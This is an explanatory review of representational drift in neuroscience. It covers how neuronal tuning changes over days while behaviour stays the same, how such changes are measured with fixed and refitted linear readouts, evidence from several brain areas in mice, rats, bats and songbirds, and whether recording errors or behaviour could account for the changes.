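# Representational drift and the stability of population readouts over time

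## What is representational drift, and what counts as a stable readout?

As a mouse runs back and forth along a short track, particular cells in its hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory and navigation, fire at particular points. When the mouse runs the same track day after day for several weeks, different cells come to fire at those points.

Representational drift is a change over time in how neurons respond to the same thing, while the animal's behaviour stays the same. It has been reported in many areas besides the hippocampus. *Statistical learning and representational drift* (Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel, 2025) cites reports from the motor, parietal, olfactory, visual and auditory cortex, and from the barrel cortex, which processes signals from a rodent's whiskers. Drift is hard to reconcile with the traditional idea that the pattern of activity evoked by a stimulus is the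 brain's representation of it. If a song evokes a different pattern next month and still sounds the same, something other than the exact pattern must explain why it sounds the same. The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary, quoted in The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain*, compares drift to a country's foreign policy, which can hold steady for decades while the people who make it enter and leave office.

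*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) uses task performance to distinguish drift from learning and forgetting. If the animal gets better at the task while its neural activity changes, the change is learning, and if it gets worse, the change is forgetting. Drift also differs from noise because it accumulates, whereas noise fluctuates around an average. A neuron never fires in quite the same way on two runs down a track, because transmitter release at synapses is partly random and because excitability and attention vary. With noise alone, activity on day 1 differs from activity on day 30 about as much as from activity on day 2. With drift, the difference grows with the interval.

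van der Veldt and colleagues also write the definition in a form that covers brains and artificial networks alike. Activity at one stage of processing, h, equals the activity of the stage before it multiplied by the connection weights, plus noise. Drift is the case in which the weights change and h changes with them, while the input to the whole system and its output stay the same. They concede that this is an ideal: an animal never receives exactly the same input or moves in exactly the same way twice, so experimenters need long recordings with many sessions.

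Researchers do not agree on the term. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, use a narrower definition that excludes changes that make the code more precise or more economical (e.g. by using fewer neurons). They add that drift in this sense implies that a readout fitted on one day will get worse later. The broader definition does not require this, and whether it happens is better settled by measurement. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022), in *Representational drift*, keep the name for consistency but question both words. "Representation" suggests an internal map of the world, but a mouse that has learned to turn right at a signal needs only activity that ends in a right turn. "Drift" has a specific meaning in physics, distinct from diffusion, and researchers had not yet established which form the neural changes take.

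### Following the same neurons for weeks

Researchers can observe representational drift only if they can find the same cell again. Most of the evidence comes from calcium imaging. Researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside the cell, as it does when the cell fires, and film the glow through a microscope. The signal measures firing indirectly and registers bursts more reliably than single spikes.

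The image shifts between sessions, so software has to match the cells. *Longitudinal tracking of neuronal activity from the same cells* introduces Track2p, a program that aligns the average images of two consecutive sessions and then pairs the cell outlines that overlap most. In *Tracking the Same Neurons across Multiple Days in Ca2+ Imaging Data*, Sheintuch and colleagues (2017) instead estimate the probability that two neighbouring outlines from different sessions belong to one neuron, and they put their error rates below 5%. Researchers who record with electrodes identify a cell by the shape of its electrical spike, but Driscoll and colleagues point out that different cells can have similar spike shapes.

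Many cells are lost between sessions even in a very large recording. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, imaged more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days. Their software could match about half of the cells between any two sessions, but the share it could follow through N sessions fell roughly as 1/N, so only about one cell in ten lasted through ten sessions. According to Peden-Asarch, Honan and colleagues (2026), in *Stars2Cells*, only 2–3% of imaging laboratories publish work that follows cells across sessions, because the existing tools perform worse over repeated recordings. Matching errors can also look like drift, because two different cells paired by mistake appear to be one cell that has changed its responses.

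### From tuning to a readout

A neuron's tuning is the way its activity depends on some variable, such as position, odour or choice. A place cell is a hippocampal neuron tuned to location, and its place field is the location where it fires. The activity of one neuron is rarely enough to identify the variable's value. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that a cell that responds most to a vertical edge may respond equally to an edge tilted slightly left and one tilted slightly right, and only other neurons can distinguish the two.

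Hence the interest in whole populations. The activity vector x is the list of activities of all recorded neurons at one moment; with n neurons it is a point in a space of n dimensions. A linear readout turns that list into one number:

score = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one per neuron, and b is a constant offset. The term w·x is the sum of each neuron's activity multiplied by its weight. The score can be an estimate of a quantity such as position, or its sign can separate two classes. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) chose this form in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* because a single downstream neuron with a few hundred inputs could compute something close to it.

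The coding direction is the direction in activity space along which two conditions differ, usually calculated as the average activity vector in one condition minus the average in the other. The null space of a readout contains every direction d in which activity can change without changing the score, which means w·d = 0. A single readout from n neurons has a null space of n − 1 dimensions, so many such changes are possible.

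Suppose four neurons respond differently before left and right turns, and the readout is w = (1, 1, −1, −1) with b = 0, so a positive score means "left". The difference between the left-turn and right-turn scores is the dot product of w and the difference in activity, because the offset b cancels. Cases A and B are two possible later states of the same four neurons.

| | Left turn | Right turn | Difference | Gap between scores |
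|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | (3, 2, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 2) | (2, 0, −2, 0) | 4 |
| Later, case A | (2, 3, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 2, 3) | (0, 2, 0, −2) | 4 |
| Later, case B | (2, 2, 3, 1) | (2, 2, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 2, −2) | 0 |

In case A every neuron has changed its tuning. Neurons 1 and 3 distinguished left from right on day 1 but no longer do, and neurons 2 and 4 now do. The gap is still 4 because the whole change lies in the null space of w. In case B the old readout gives 0 for both turns, but a new readout, (0, 0, 1, −1), restores the gap of 4, so the information is still there. Fewer neurons changed in case B than in case A, since neuron 2 is still uninformative. The number of neurons that change therefore does not predict whether a readout will keep working.

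*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* lists four common measures of how much a code drifts: how similar the firing rates are on two days, how far preferred stimuli have moved, how many cells fade in and out, and how accurate a readout from one day is on another. Turnover is a related measure, the share of a group of neurons that has left the group by a later time. Only the accuracy of an old readout directly measures whether that readout still works. In case A, the firing patterns would show heavy drift, but the old readout would lose no accuracy.

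### Three tests of stability

Rule and colleagues applied three tests to one set of recordings from the posterior parietal cortex (a region that helps plan and guide movement) of mice running a virtual maze.

The least demanding test is to refit the readout each day and check it on held-out data from that day. In the maze, which was 4.5 metres long, refitted readouts located the mouse with an average error of 47 centimetres, against about 1.5 metres by chance. Success shows that a weighted sum can extract the information on that day. It does not show that anything has stayed the same, because the codes on two days could be unrelated and both would pass. Failure does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be in unrecorded neurons or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

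A fixed readout is a much more demanding test, because weights fitted on one day must work for the same neurons on another. If the readout keeps its accuracy, the weights need no updating over that interval. If it fails, as in case B, activity has changed in directions that affect this particular w, though another w might have done better. Rule and colleagues stress that many different weightings do about equally well on a single day, so a readout fitted to one day can easily miss a direction that lasts. In the example, (2, 0, 0, −2) and (1, 1, −1, −1) both give a gap of 4 on day 1, so it is impossible to tell from that day's data which of them will fail in case B.

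Finally, one can fit a single readout to all the days, which Rule and colleagues call a concatenated decoder. They chose the weights that minimized the total squared error over all sessions. In the example, (2, 0, 0, −2) is a joint readout that gives a gap of 4 on day 1 and in both case A and case B. If each neuron carries independent noise of the same size, the noise in the score is proportional to the length of w. Since (2, 0, 0, −2) is twice as long as the refitted (0, 0, 1, −1), it gives the same gap with twice the noise. The mouse data show a similar tradeoff. Joint readouts recovered the animal's movements, but less accurately than readouts refitted each day.

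A successful joint readout shows that some direction kept the information throughout the days studied. Because the readout was fitted to all of those days, its success is little evidence that it would work on the next day unless it is tested there. With many neurons and few days, some weighting may also work by chance, even if the codes are unrelated. Rule and colleagues therefore compared their result with those from shuffled neuron identities and from simulated random drift, and the readout performed better on the real data than on either.

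Leaving noise aside, a day-1 readout that works every day is also a joint readout, and if a joint readout works, refitting each day works too. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, if the coding direction flips from (2, 0, −2, 0) to (−2, 0, 2, 0), refitting works on both days, but no single readout does.

Realignment can also restore an old readout without changing its weights. It fits a map from new activity back to old activity, then applies the old weights to the mapped activity. In case B, it would be enough to feed the activity of neuron 3 into the slot for neuron 1, and that of neuron 4 into the slot for neuron 3. The difference then becomes (2, 0, −2, 0) again and the gap returns to 4. This still requires a correction, but to the readout's input rather than its weights.

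None of these procedures shows how the mouse's own brain reads out the activity, because the experimenter fits each readout using the mouse's actual position. When a fixed readout fails and the mouse still performs well, the synapses onto downstream neurons may have changed, or those neurons may always have relied on a more durable direction in the population activity than the one the experimenter found. Telling these apart takes evidence about the downstream circuit. So "the information is still present", "a readout fitted once still works" and "the system that uses the information has adapted" are separate claims that each need their own evidence.

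### The same terms in artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from a weighted combination of its inputs. The activations of one layer make up an activity vector. A probe is a linear readout that a researcher trains on these vectors, and it follows the same formula, w·x + b. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trains probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and notes that movement perpendicular to w, in the null space, leaves the score unchanged. Researchers often grade probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. A concept direction is a direction in activation space that is associated with a concept. Tsatsos obtains one for harmfulness by subtracting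 the average activation on safe prompts from the average on unsafe prompts. A steering direction is one that researchers add to or remove from the activations to change what the model does.

In language models, drift is measured over the course of training instead of over weeks. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large collection, and its developers save copies of its weights, called checkpoints. Fine-tuning then trains the finished model further on a narrower set of examples. A model made by training an earlier one further is called its successor. This further training may be instruction tuning, which turns the model into a chat assistant, or distillation, which trains it on the outputs of a stronger model. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) applies the same definition of turnover to checkpoints. If 30% of the units that respond most to a piece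 of Python grammar at one checkpoint have left that group by a later one, turnover is 0.3.

Artificial neural networks avoid some experimental problems, since a researcher can record every unit, knows which unit is which, and can present exactly the same input twice. But fine-tuning usually aims to change behaviour, so a difference between a model and its successor may be partly learning, in van der Veldt and colleagues' sense, and partly drift.

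Even in a very simple network, some of the three claims can hold while others fail. In a deep linear network each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so with two layers the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹, where R is any invertible matrix, leaves the output the same for every input, but the hidden units can respond quite differently. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a random walk among weight settings that all compute the same function. During this walk, the best linear readout of the initial hidden activity soon fails, but the network's own output never changes because its later weights change to compensate for changes in the earlier ones.

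## How much does the tuning of single neurons change over days?

The tuning of single neurons can change almost completely or hardly at all, depending on the brain area, what the neurons respond to and how researchers measure the change. In the mouse olfactory cortex, responses to an odour lose nearly all resemblance to the earlier ones within about a month. In zebra finches, the neurons that time the song continue to fire at the same point in the song, to within a few hundredths of a second, for weeks. Most of the experiments also tested a fixed readout.

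### Place cells in the hippocampus

In 2013, researchers published recordings of 2,960 cells in CA1, a subregion of the hippocampus, from four mice. Each mouse carried a microscope weighing less than 2 grams, which filmed its cells in ten sessions over 45 days as it ran back and forth on a familiar 84 cm track.

A cell counted as a place cell on a given day if its activity carried statistically significant information about the mouse's position. About a fifth of the cells found in each session were place cells. That share stayed constant for weeks, but which cells made it up changed. Of the cells with a place field in one session, about 25% had one again five days later and about 15% had one 30 days later. Part of this turnover came from cells that fell silent. More than half of all cells were active in only one or two of the ten sessions, and fewer than 3% were active in all ten.

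About 31% of all recorded cells were active in any one session, and a fifth of those were place cells, so the baseline chance of a random cell being a place cell that day was roughly 6%. Even after 30 days, a former place cell was more than twice as likely as a random cell to have a place field.

Cells that regained a field nearly always regained it in the same spot. The centre of the field moved by a median of 3.5 cm, while the median field was 24 cm wide. Cells changed from day to day mostly in whether they had a field, and much less in where it was.

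The researchers then tested whether the overlap was enough to locate the mouse, using a Bayesian decoder that estimates the most probable position from the observed activity and each cell's known tuning. The median error was nearly always below 7 cm when they trained and tested the decoder on the same day, and about 7 to 13 cm when they used different days, even 30 days apart. However, the test was favourable because the decoder used only cells that had place fields on both days, and choosing those cells requires data from the later day. A downstream neuron that had set its weights on the first day would also get input from the other 75–85% of that day's place cells, some of which would still be active but no longer informative about position.

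A cell's activity level and how steadily it fired within a session did not predict whether it would be a place cell again. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* that each field's history was a better predictor. They filmed CA1 in six mice for up to 56 days while the mice learned two mazes, each with 17 decision points along a correct path of 8 to 9 metres. They tracked fields instead of cells because most place cells have several fields on routes this long (6.7 on average in the first maze), and one field can vanish while another in the same cell persists.

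In the first maze, a newly formed field had a 52.5% chance of being active in the next session, usually about two days later. After eight active sessions in a row, the chance was 90%. A field that had been silent for one session returned in the next about 30% of the time, but one that had been silent for eight sessions returned only 3.5% of the time. In the first maze, 352 fields were active for 18 sessions in a row, which spanned at least 40 days. If every field had kept its initial 52.5% chance, only about one in 57,000 would have lasted that long.

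This could be because each active session strengthens a field, or because fields differ in durability from the start and the fragile ones vanish early. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation because, of the ten models they compared, the best predictions came from those in which activity raises a field's odds of survival and silence lowers them. Under either explanation, turnover in a recording depends on how old the fields are. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, many fields disappeared early, but the loss later slowed to about 1% of the surviving fields per session, even though the rule governing each field stayed the same.

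These mice were also still learning. Their correct decisions in the first maze rose from 51% to 97%, so part of the early change is learning rather than drift in van der Veldt and colleagues' sense. But fields that formed early and late in training mostly had similar odds of survival, which suggests that learning does not explain the pattern. A position decoder trained on one session and tested on another did worse the longer the gap between them, though this drop in performance shrank as training went on.

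Hippocampal codes can be much more stable than this. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* (Franco and Goard, 2024) cites evidence that cells in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, are more stable than those in CA1, and that CA1 neurons in bats keep stable maps of highly repeatable flights for weeks.

### Parietal neurons during a practised task

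Drift is more puzzling in a brain area that the animal needs for its task. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, pointed out that some earlier recordings came from tasks that did not require the region under study. They trained five mice to run a virtual T-shaped maze. White or black walls at the start indicated which way to turn at the end. In between, the walls looked the same on every trial. Once the mice had mastered the task, the team imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex almost daily for about a month. Rule and colleagues later applied their three tests to these recordings.

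Driscoll and colleagues tested whether the mice needed this area by using light to activate inhibitory neurons there in a separate group of animals. Performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance, and the effect was similar weeks after the mice had learned the task. They note that the inhibition may have spread beyond the target area.

On a typical day, 29% of the active neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial. Only about 2% did so on every day the team could identify them. The mice might have run differently from one day to the next. To account for this, the team also fitted a model to each neuron that predicted its activity from the mouse's running and position, the type of trial and the reward, then tested whether a model from one day could predict the same neuron's activity on another. After about 20 days, a neuron was more likely to have lost or changed its relationship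 to the task than to have kept it. About 7% of neurons were consistent by a strict criterion, which required the model to work in more than 95% of comparisons between days that were 10 to 20 days apart.

Only 4.7% of neurons reversed their preference, going from firing significantly more on one type of trial to firing significantly more on the other. Randomly reassigning the neurons' identities would have produced 45–50%, and 1.4% appeared to reverse even within a single day. Reversals harm a fixed readout more than lost preferences do, because a neuron that reverses reduces the gap between the two scores, while one that stops distinguishing left from right adds nothing to it.

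Linear decoders trained on one day got worse with time, but they could still tell the two kinds of trial apart better than chance, and they did better with more neurons. A decoder using the 20 most consistent cells performed poorly for most of the trial and became accurate and durable only near the end, as the mouse turned. For most of the trial, a decoder using the 20 least consistent cells did better when tested up to a week after training. Inhibiting the area in the first half of the trial caused many more errors, but inhibiting it in the second half had no significant effect. The most consistent cells were therefore most informative when the mouse no longer needed the area, so their activity may reflect the turn more than guide it.

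The team next taught two of the mice two additional cues, one after the other, each requiring a particular turn. Activity changed more within a session when a new cue appeared, but the rate of change from day to day stayed about the same, whereas it might have risen if drift were a by-product of learning. Neurons that responded to a new cue were more likely than random neurons to have responded to one of the old cues within the previous ten days. The same shifting pool of cells thus carried both new and old associations, and the mice continued to perform well on the familiar cues. With only two mice, a small effect on the rate of drift would have been hard to detect.

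### Odours and images

Signals from the nose reach the olfactory bulb first and then the piriform cortex, where many researchers have thought the brain identifies odours. The two areas differ greatly in stability. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that, over months of imaging, both single neurons and the population in the bulb responded to odours fairly consistently.

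Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) found in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* that the tuning of units in the piriform cortex changed almost completely within 32 days. They cemented electrodes to the skulls of six mice and followed 379 units (electrical signals that they attributed to single neurons). Every eight days they presented four or eight odours, seven times each. Within a single day, how strongly a unit responded to an odour in some trials predicted how strongly it responded in others with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.94. Between days, R² fell to 0.52 after 8 days, 0.31 after 16, 0.22 after 24 and 0.08 after 32. Only 2.8% of the units responded stably throughout. The proportion of units that responded to an odour hardly changed, so the area as a whole had not become less responsive.

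A fixed linear readout did almost as badly. A classifier that used activity from the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff identified the odour correctly 74% of the time on the first day and 33% of the time on day 32, when chance was 25%. Training a classifier on several earlier days together did not improve its accuracy on later days. Which units were informative over the first 24 days did not reliably predict which would be informative on day 32.

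The mice in that experiment smelled the odours without performing a task, so it does not show that they still perceived the odours in the same way. Schoonover and colleagues addressed this in five mice by pairing one odour with a foot shock. The mice kept trying to escape from that odour for the rest of the experiment, while its representation drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours. The team measured drift as the angle between the population's average activity vectors on different days, where 90° means no similarity. The response to the shock-paired odour drifted by 1.2° a day and responses to neutral odours by 1.0°, a difference well within the error. Stable behaviour did not require a stable piriform response, but other parts of the brain may have been enough for the escape response. The team did not test this by inactivating the piriform cortex, as Driscoll and colleagues had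 done with the parietal cortex.

Frequent exposure, by contrast, slowed the drift. Responses to odours that the mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4° a day, compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar odours in the same neurons. When daily exposure stopped after 16 days, responses to familiar and unfamiliar odours both drifted by about 1.0° a day. The effect of experience varies between brain areas. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* cites studies in the hippocampus in which experience made place cells less stable.

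In primary visual cortex (V1), the amount of drift depends on the stimulus. Marks and Goard (2021) showed mice drifting gratings (moving striped patterns) and natural movies. According to Franco and Goard's summary, responses to the gratings were highly stable over several weeks, while the same population's responses to the movies changed progressively over days to weeks. A general loss of signal would have affected both. *Quantifying stimulus-relevant representational drift using cross-modality contrastive learning* (2023) cites this work among attempts to show that a decoder can still recover the stimulus reliably despite week-to-week drift.

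Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, looked for drift across the visual system in public data from the Allen Brain Institute. One dataset contained calcium imaging of nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas, with three sessions per mouse on different days. The other contained electrode recordings of nearly 100,000 units from 58 mice, with one session per mouse. In both, the mice watched the same natural movies repeatedly.

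The team separated two ways in which a neuron's responses can change. It may become more or less active overall, or it may come to prefer different moments of the movie. They measured the first by correlating all neurons' average rates between two viewings, and the second by correlating each neuron's profile of activity across the movie. Both correlations fell over minutes in all six areas. Over days, the rates continued to drift clearly, but the correlation between profiles showed only a modest downward trend. With gratings, in most areas only the rates changed over tens of minutes. Rates also drifted in periods without a visual stimulus, which suggests that the cells' excitability changes. Changes in arousal or running may also contribute, since *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* argues that these can alter activity in any area, even one that does not process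 the images.

A decoder that estimated the moment of the movie from the neurons' activity also became less accurate as the time between viewings grew. Drift was not slower in areas closer to the eye, although Deitch and colleagues had expected those areas to be the most stable, since later stages depend on them. V1 was less stable than LM, which receives its output. The lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to V1, drifted faster than a higher visual region of the thalamus. The rate of drift did not differ significantly between layers of the cortex.

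### Different variables in the same neurons

A single brain area can keep one kind of information much longer than another. Franco and Goard studied the retrosplenial cortex, which helps animals relate their surroundings to their own position and movements. In 18 experiments, they imaged 4,701 neurons over five consecutive days while six mice turned a joystick left or right depending on which of two virtual mazes they saw. They trained linear classifiers on the first day's data to identify the maze, the mouse's choice and whether the trial was rewarded, then applied them unchanged to the other days.

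To compare the variables, Franco and Goard fitted an exponential decay to each classifier's performance above chance. The time constant is the time it takes for this advantage to fall to about 37% of its initial value. In data pooled across mice, it was 7.3 days for the maze and 1.9 days for the choice. At those rates, after four days a classifier would keep about 58% of its advantage for the maze and about 12% for the choice. For the outcome of the trial, the time constant was 2.2 days just after the decision but 35.7 days during the reward period. Franco and Goard note that the reward itself, or increased licking, might account for the 35.7-day figure, which is also an extrapolation because it is seven times as long as the experiment.

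Individual experiments showed the same order with smaller differences, from 1.6 days for choice to 5.1 days for outcome during the reward period. Even among neurons that carried information about both maze and choice on day 1, more kept their information about the maze than about the choice. A neuron's tuning to one variable can therefore persist while its tuning to another fades, so describing the neuron simply as stable or unstable is misleading. Classifiers trained afresh each day could still identify every variable, including the choice.

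One weakness of the experiment, which is hard to avoid in tasks of this kind, is that each comparison uses fairly little data. The maze determines the choice on correct trials, so only errors can separate the two. The team therefore compared equal numbers of correct and incorrect trials, but the mice made an average of about 14 errors per session.

### Movement and song

The strongest evidence of stable tuning comes from movements that animals repeat in almost the same way each time. In *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues trained six rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own sequence of movements and then kept to it. The team recorded continuously for weeks, using electrodes in the motor cortex of three rats and the dorsolateral striatum of the other three. The striatum is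 a deeper structure, and rats need this part of it to learn and perform the skill.

The team compared each neuron's average time course of firing during the lever presses across days. Among the 49 neurons they could follow for at least two weeks, the correlation between days stayed high throughout. Correlations between different neurons were close to zero, so the similarity did not come from a rhythm shared by all the cells.

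Tuning drifted slowly. When the team fitted an exponential decline to every neuron recorded for at least four days, the median time constant was 87 days in the striatum and 29 days in the motor cortex. Neurons recorded for longer appeared more stable, possibly because a rat's motivation or internal state can vary over several days and then return to normal, which looks like drift in a short recording. After allowing for this, the team estimated time constants of 103 days in the striatum and 75 days in the motor cortex.

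Even these figures may understate the stability, because the rats' paw movements also changed slightly over the weeks, although the rats still earned their rewards. Jensen and colleagues found that a neuron's activity tended to change more between days on which the movements changed more. The correlation between the two changes averaged 0.30 in the striatum and 0.25 in the motor cortex. These values were close to the 0.38 and 0.22 for simulated neurons whose firing depended on the movements in a fixed way. A decoder that estimated the movements from neural activity performed no worse over time, but this test used a single group of 16 neurons.

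The stability of the activity does not seem to depend on the skill itself. The team also recorded during the "wet dog shake", an innate movement rats use to dry themselves, and found time constants of 102 days in the striatum and 75 days in the motor cortex. Circuits elsewhere in the brain generate this shake. Rats also need the motor cortex to learn the lever task but not to perform it once learned. Stable activity, like drifting activity, can therefore occur in an area that the behaviour does not currently depend on.

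Birdsong allows an even more precise comparison, but two research groups reached conflicting results. An adult zebra finch sings one song for life, and its timing varies by less than 2% between renditions. Neurons in HVC, a brain area that controls singing, fire short bursts at exact moments in the song. Liberti and colleagues (2016) tracked these neurons with head-mounted microscopes and reported that about 40% of the cells that send signals out of HVC changed their activity over five days.

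Katlowitz, Picardo and Long (2018), in *Stable Sequential Activity Underlying the Maintenance of a Precisely Executed Skilled Behavior*, found almost no change in the activity of single neurons. They followed 339 neurons in eight birds for 2 to 57 days. Of the 333 cells whose bursts they could time, 321 kept the same number of bursts over an average of 12 days. Four of the others fell silent, and most of the rest alternated between one burst and several. The timing of a typical burst varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 13.4 milliseconds, or about 1.5% of the song's length. These deviations did not grow with the number of days since the first recording, which points to noise rather than drift.

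Katlowitz and colleagues suggest that Liberti and colleagues may have mistaken one neuron for another, because the head-mounted microscopes collected light from a range of depths and could blur neighbouring cells together. Katlowitz's team used a two-photon microscope, which collected light from a thin layer of tissue and let them recognise each cell by its shape. This makes their result more convincing, but it does not prove that misidentification caused the changes Liberti and colleagues saw. Katlowitz's team did not train a decoder, though one based on burst times would have needed little adjustment.

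HVC may also be a special case. Jensen and colleagues point out that it serves a single song, which the bird learns mainly during a limited period of development, while a mammal uses the same motor areas for many different movements. They also found stable tuning in rats, so stability does not require such a specialised circuit.

### Comparing the results

Driscoll and colleagues proposed that areas close to the senses or the muscles need stable codes, while the association areas that connect them, such as the parietal cortex, benefit from flexible ones. The results from the motor system and HVC fit this proposal. The piriform cortex does not, since it is a primary sensory area but drifts almost completely within a month. The order that Deitch and colleagues found among visual areas does not fit either. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that the piriform cortex drifts because its inputs from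 the olfactory bulb have no apparent spatial order.

| Area | Interval | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus (CA1), track | 5 and 30 days | Place cells that have a place field again | 25% and 15% |
| Hippocampus (CA1), maze | One session to the next | Active fields that stay active | 52.5% if new, 90% after eight active sessions |
| Posterior parietal cortex | 10–20 days | Neurons with a consistent relationship to the task | About 7% |
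| Olfactory bulb | Months | Responses of single neurons to odours | Fairly stable |
| Piriform cortex | 32 days | R² between response strengths | 0.08 (0.94 within a day) |
| Primary visual cortex | Weeks | Responses to gratings and natural movies | Stable for gratings, progressive change for movies |
| Six visual areas | Days | Correlation of activity rates and of tuning | Clear fall in rates, modest trend in tuning |
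| Retrosplenial cortex | 5 days | Time constant of a fixed readout | 1.9 days for choice, 7.3 days for maze |
| Striatum and motor cortex | Days to weeks | Time constant of similarity in firing | 87 and 29 days |
| HVC | 12 days on average | Neurons that keep their number of bursts | 96% |

The last column can't be used to rank the areas, because the studies used different measures. The first row counts cells that pass a statistical threshold, so a cell whose field weakens slightly can count as lost although a correlation would barely change. An R² of 0.08 looks much more drastic than the equivalent correlation of about 0.28. The accuracy of a fixed readout depends on how many neurons it uses, and a time constant for a readout measures something different from a time constant for the firing of single cells. The recording methods also differed, with some teams using calcium imaging and others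 electrodes. Comparisons within one experiment avoid most of these problems, for example between familiar and unfamiliar odours in the same piriform neurons, or between maze and choice in the same retrosplenial neurons.

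## Could the recording or the animal's behaviour explain the changes?

When several teams first described representational drift nearly two decades ago, many of their colleagues attributed it to experimental error, such as a faulty analysis or an electrode that had slipped and picked up a different cell. The Transmitter describes a poll of roughly 100 neuroscientists at a meeting on drift at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Before the talks, five voted that drift was largely a measurement artefact or the result of weak statistics. By the end of the meeting, nobody definitely held that view.

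The sceptics argued, with good reason, that a stable code will appear to drift if researchers mistake one neuron for another or if the animal's behaviour changes between recording days. Both problems become more likely as the interval grows, because the brain shifts under the microscope and the animal's habits change. The resulting errors can therefore build up over time, just as real drift does. Steady performance does not show that behaviour stayed the same, since a mouse can make the same correct turn while running faster or paying less attention.

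### Is it the same neuron?

The software that matches cells between sessions can pair two different cells by mistake (a false match) or fail to pair a cell with itself (a missed match). A missed match makes one cell seem to fall silent and a new one seem to appear.

*Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* explains how the probabilistic method of Sheintuch and colleagues estimates the rate of each error. After aligning the sessions, the program calculates how similar in shape each pair of outlines is, using every pair from different sessions that lie within 14 micrometres of each other. Pairs that belong to one cell tend to score higher than pairs that belong to two, so the program fits a separate curve to each group. The overlap between the curves gives the expected error rates.

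This estimate covers only cells that appear in the images. A cell missing on day 10 may have fallen silent or moved out of focus. *Temporal drift of sleep-wake representations in hypothalamic neuronal ensembles* also measures how far the whole image moved between consecutive days, but this detects only sideways movement, and a cell can also disappear when the tissue moves up or down. A more direct solution is to make all the neurons produce a second protein that glows in another colour whether or not the cell fires. *Simultaneous two-color imaging with a dual-channel miniscope in freely behaving mice* describes a small microscope that films both colours. A neuron that is visible in the second colour but dark in the first is still in the picture and has either gone quiet or fires too little for the indicator to detect.

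The share of cells that count as silent varies greatly between recordings. In the 2013 hippocampal recordings, about 31% of the cells were active in any one session. *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment* reports about 88% for the same part of the hippocampus. In that study, a cell active in one session had about a 90% chance of being active in any later one, with no obvious decline over several days. The studies used different tasks as well as different microscopes, but the gap suggests that some "silent" cells would have counted as active in a more sensitive recording. Even the 88% is a share of only the cells that the software detected, and the software can outline a cell accurately only if the cell fires at least once.

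Liberti, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats*, checked for the same problem by eye. They labelled 1,038 clearly visible cells in their sharpest images and looked for each one in the neighbouring sessions. Only 2.6% appeared or vanished from one session to the next. Most of the cells they lost over longer periods had faded gradually from the image, which suggests that the focus had shifted, not that the cells had fallen silent.

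False matches, where the software mistakes two different cells for the same one, are easier to rule out as the main cause of drift. When place cells in the 2013 recordings regained a field, it was nearly always in the same place as before. If false matches had been common, many of the later fields would have been in unrelated places.

The calcium indicator could also cause errors, because it can miss single spikes and its signal may change over weeks. Electrodes need no indicator, and Schoonover and colleagues used them to find some of the most extensive drift on record, in the piriform cortex. Electrodes can move, but movement should affect a neuron's responses to all odours alike. In that experiment, the same neurons' responses to familiar odours drifted less than half as fast as their responses to unfamiliar ones. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift* (2025),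 GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues found that inhibiting cells in the dentate gyrus reduces drift in CA1, which a recording fault would not explain either.

### Running and arousal

Even with perfect matching, the animal's state may have changed. The activity of neurons in the visual cortex depends on whether the mouse is running and how alert it is, as well as on what is on the screen. In *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, Sadra Sadeh and Claudia Clopath argue that researchers who track only the stimulus can mistake such effects for drift.

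Suppose a movie frame makes two neurons fire at rates of 5 and 1, and running adds 4 to the second neuron's rate whatever the mouse sees. When the mouse starts to run, the activity vector for that frame changes from (5, 1) to (5, 5), even though neither neuron has changed its tuning to the movie or to running.

Sadeh and Clopath looked for this effect in public electrode recordings from the Allen Institute, the same source that Deitch and colleagues used to document drift. Mice watched a 30-second movie repeatedly in two blocks more than an hour apart. For each pair of viewings, Sadeh and Clopath correlated the activity vectors in the primary visual cortex and measured the change in pupil size, a sign of arousal. Responses were most alike when pupil size and running changed least. In mice that behaved much the same in both blocks, responses remained fairly stable despite the time between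 them. Responses drifted most in mice whose pupils changed most. This relationship was weaker in a second dataset with longer blocks, possibly because behaviour varied more within each block.

Arousal could alter a neuron's response in two ways:

scaling: response = g × S + noise

adding: response = S + B + noise

Here S is the neuron's response to the movie, g is a multiplier that depends on arousal, and B is the neuron's response to the animal's behaviour. If arousal scaled the response to the movie, it should most affect the neurons that respond most reliably to the movie. Sadeh and Clopath found no relationship between a neuron's reliability and how much arousal affected it, which favours an additive effect.

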